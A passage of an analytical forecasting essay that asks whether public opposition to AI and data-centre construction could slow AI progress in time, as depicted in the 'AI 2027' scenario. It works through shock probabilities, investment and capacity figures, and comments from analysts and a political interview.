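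Leicht's point about computing power also supports the view that a backlash would come too late. If the supply for 2027 was mostly settled in 2025, public anger in 2027 can't reduce it much and will mainly affect the supply around 2029. Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, according to Fitzgerald. Governments could act faster by restricting how companies use the computers they already have, as the President does in Yitzi's timeline. Such restrictions are probably the only kind of backlash that would work in time in a one-year race.

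### Three shocks at 30% each

Yitzi's timeline also raises the question of how to read a story that leaves out every unlikely event. If the three shocks that Kokotajlo and colleagues used as an illustration (a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, at 30% each) are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

A future with no war, crash or unrest has a probability of 34%. A future with just one of these has a probability of about 15% for each. The calm future is more than twice as likely as any other combination, so it belongs on the modal path, but it will be wrong about two times in three.

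The shocks are unlikely to be independent, since a war could easily cause a crash. Each shock has a 30% chance overall in every row of the table, and only the connections between the shocks change. In the second row, a war raises the chance of each of the other two shocks to 60%, so without a war each has a chance of about 17%.

| Connection between the shocks | None happens | At least one | All three |
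|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34% | 66% | 3% |
| War makes the others more likely | 48% | 52% | 11% |
| They always come together | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| They never come together | 10% | 90% | 0% |

When shocks tend to come together, both a calm future and a disastrous one become more likely. In the second row, the chance of all three shocks is four times what it would be if they were independent. The last row, where shocks never come together, is less realistic, but it shows that even a shock with a 30% chance can be on the most likely path. In that row, a war alone is three times as likely as calm.

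Public unrest also differs from the other two shocks because AI itself can cause it. Leicht's argument implies that the chance of unrest depends on how fast AI is moving. Suppose that progress at the scenario's pace raised it to 60%, while a crash and a war stayed at 30% and all three were independent. The chance of at least one would then be

$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \approx 80\%$$

and unrest would belong on the modal path. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly accept this, since their main storyline includes a massive backlash in October 2027. But they don't let it reduce OpenBrain's computing power, so readers have to estimate for themselves how much delay to add.

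### How quickly politics might react

In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview from before the 2026 midterms, Leicht said he thinks even a small loss of jobs could cause a crisis, and that a few local cases could be enough. Governments can offer early retirement to a 55-year-old steelworker, but not to a graduate whose career never starts. Many voters have children who hope for an office job, so he expects them to sympathise with these graduates more than they did with steelworkers. Politicians can also fit AI into stories they already tell about tech oligarchs and coastal elites.

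Leicht is much less sure that safety will become a major political issue. He sees few ways for AI to frighten the public without first causing a catastrophe. The public reaction in *AI 2027* depends on such a scare, the leaked memo, so Leicht expects a weaker reaction over safety than the scenario depicts.

He expected politicians to stay fairly quiet until the midterms, study the results, and then decide in 2027 that they could not face another election without having done something. AI 2027 also treats that year as decisive, so new laws would have to pass within months to make a difference. But if AI continues to progress more slowly than the scenario predicted, the equivalent of October 2027 would come in early 2029, and Congress would have about two years to act. That delay may give the public a chance to act, even if resistance never slows AI down.

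### Whether resistance slowed AI in 2026

By 2026, companies had deployed AI widely and opposition was growing quickly, so if Leicht is right, there should be early signs of a slowdown. There are hardly any in the investment figures. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% in a year, according to Fitzgerald. Their plans for the whole year rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July. In October, the top of that range fell by $5 billion because Microsoft cut its forecast after outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, while Meta raised the lower end of its own. Local opposition may have contributed to those delays, but the cut is less than 1% of the four companies' total. Fitzgerald expects them to spend about $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry agrees to slow down.

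Spending might have grown even faster without the opposition. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply, so the company could presumably have used more data centres. Delays to construction are therefore a better test of the opposition's effect than spending is.

*The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports that local governments passed 173 moratoriums on data centres in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. Yet the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the industry may add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor), and construction of nearly half of this is already at an advanced stage. New York's pause on environmental permits has delayed nearly one gigawatt, or about 2% of the capacity estimated for 2027. An audit in Texas is adding months to projects waiting to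 connect to the grid. Local opposition, permits and power supply problems have delayed a $165 billion project in New Mexico, though it is hard to say how much each contributed.

In a November note described in Asianet Newsable's *The AI Buildout Has A New Problem, And It’s Not Nvidia*, JPMorgan Asset Management strategist Stephanie Aliaga called the opposition to data centers "more bark than bite, so far". Capacity under construction grew by nearly 50% in the first half of 2026, and most states that considered a moratorium haven't passed one. The number of blocked and delayed projects fell from 75 in the first quarter to 45 in the second, even as moratoriums spread, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Developers may have learned to avoid hostile towns.

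Another forecast is less reassuring for the industry. Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, an article on a Swedish business site, reports that Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on time, and about 50% of the capacity planned for the year after. These delays have many causes, including shortages of power and equipment. But suppose that opposition caused all of them, and that the computing for the largest models fell by the full 40%. At fourfold growth a year, AI companies would make up the loss in

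$$\frac{\ln (1/0.6)}{\ln 4} \approx 0.37 \text{ years}$$

or between four and five months. The real effect of opposition in 2027 is probably much smaller, since the late data centres are only part of the total and companies can give their largest models priority.

There is even less evidence that resistance has delayed new models. OpenAI's pauses and cancelled release followed failures of its own systems. In 2025, before most of the moratoriums, AI progress was already slower than in the scenario.

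Public consent has also cost companies little so far. Aliaga notes that Amazon and Google have each announced about $1 billion of investment in local communities, which for Amazon is less than half a percent of its planned capital spending for 2026. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, suggested paying every household in a willing town $20,000 a year for ten years. In a town of 5,000 households, that would cost $1 billion, or about 0.6% of the price of the New Mexico project. Leicht agreed that companies can probably buy off very local resistance, although he thinks people may also come to resent so much outside money. He was less sure that payments would work with states, where a data centre gives politicians something visible to attack and the argument soon turns to money and outside influence.

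If states refuse, companies can try to build abroad, for example in Australia, as Leicht suggested. But *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, an opinion article in The Straits Times, describes protests in 15 European countries in November 2026 and resistance in Chile, India, Japan, Malaysia and Indonesia. It predicts that construction will continue "more slowly and expensively". Higher costs alone would not delay AI by much, as the tariff example shows, but a shortage of places to build could.

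Resistance is more likely to affect projects that have not yet started. Aliaga considers construction from 2028 onwards the most exposed, because those projects still need permits, power and finance. Developers have announced more than 430 gigawatts in the United States, but only 59% of that is under active development. Dagens PS reports that American banks and asset managers now check local support and permits before they lend. This is the clearest evidence that some investors depend on public consent, though they need it from people near the site rather than from the whole country.

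What these lenders do is a fairer test of Leicht's argument than spending in 2026. If he is right, data centre plans for 2028 and 2029 should shrink most where opposition is strongest, even while demand for computing still exceeds supply. If falling demand caused the slowdown, companies would cancel projects in friendly states too. But neither kind of slowdown would do much to stop an AI acceleration that began in 2027, because it would run on data centres that are already built or nearly finished.
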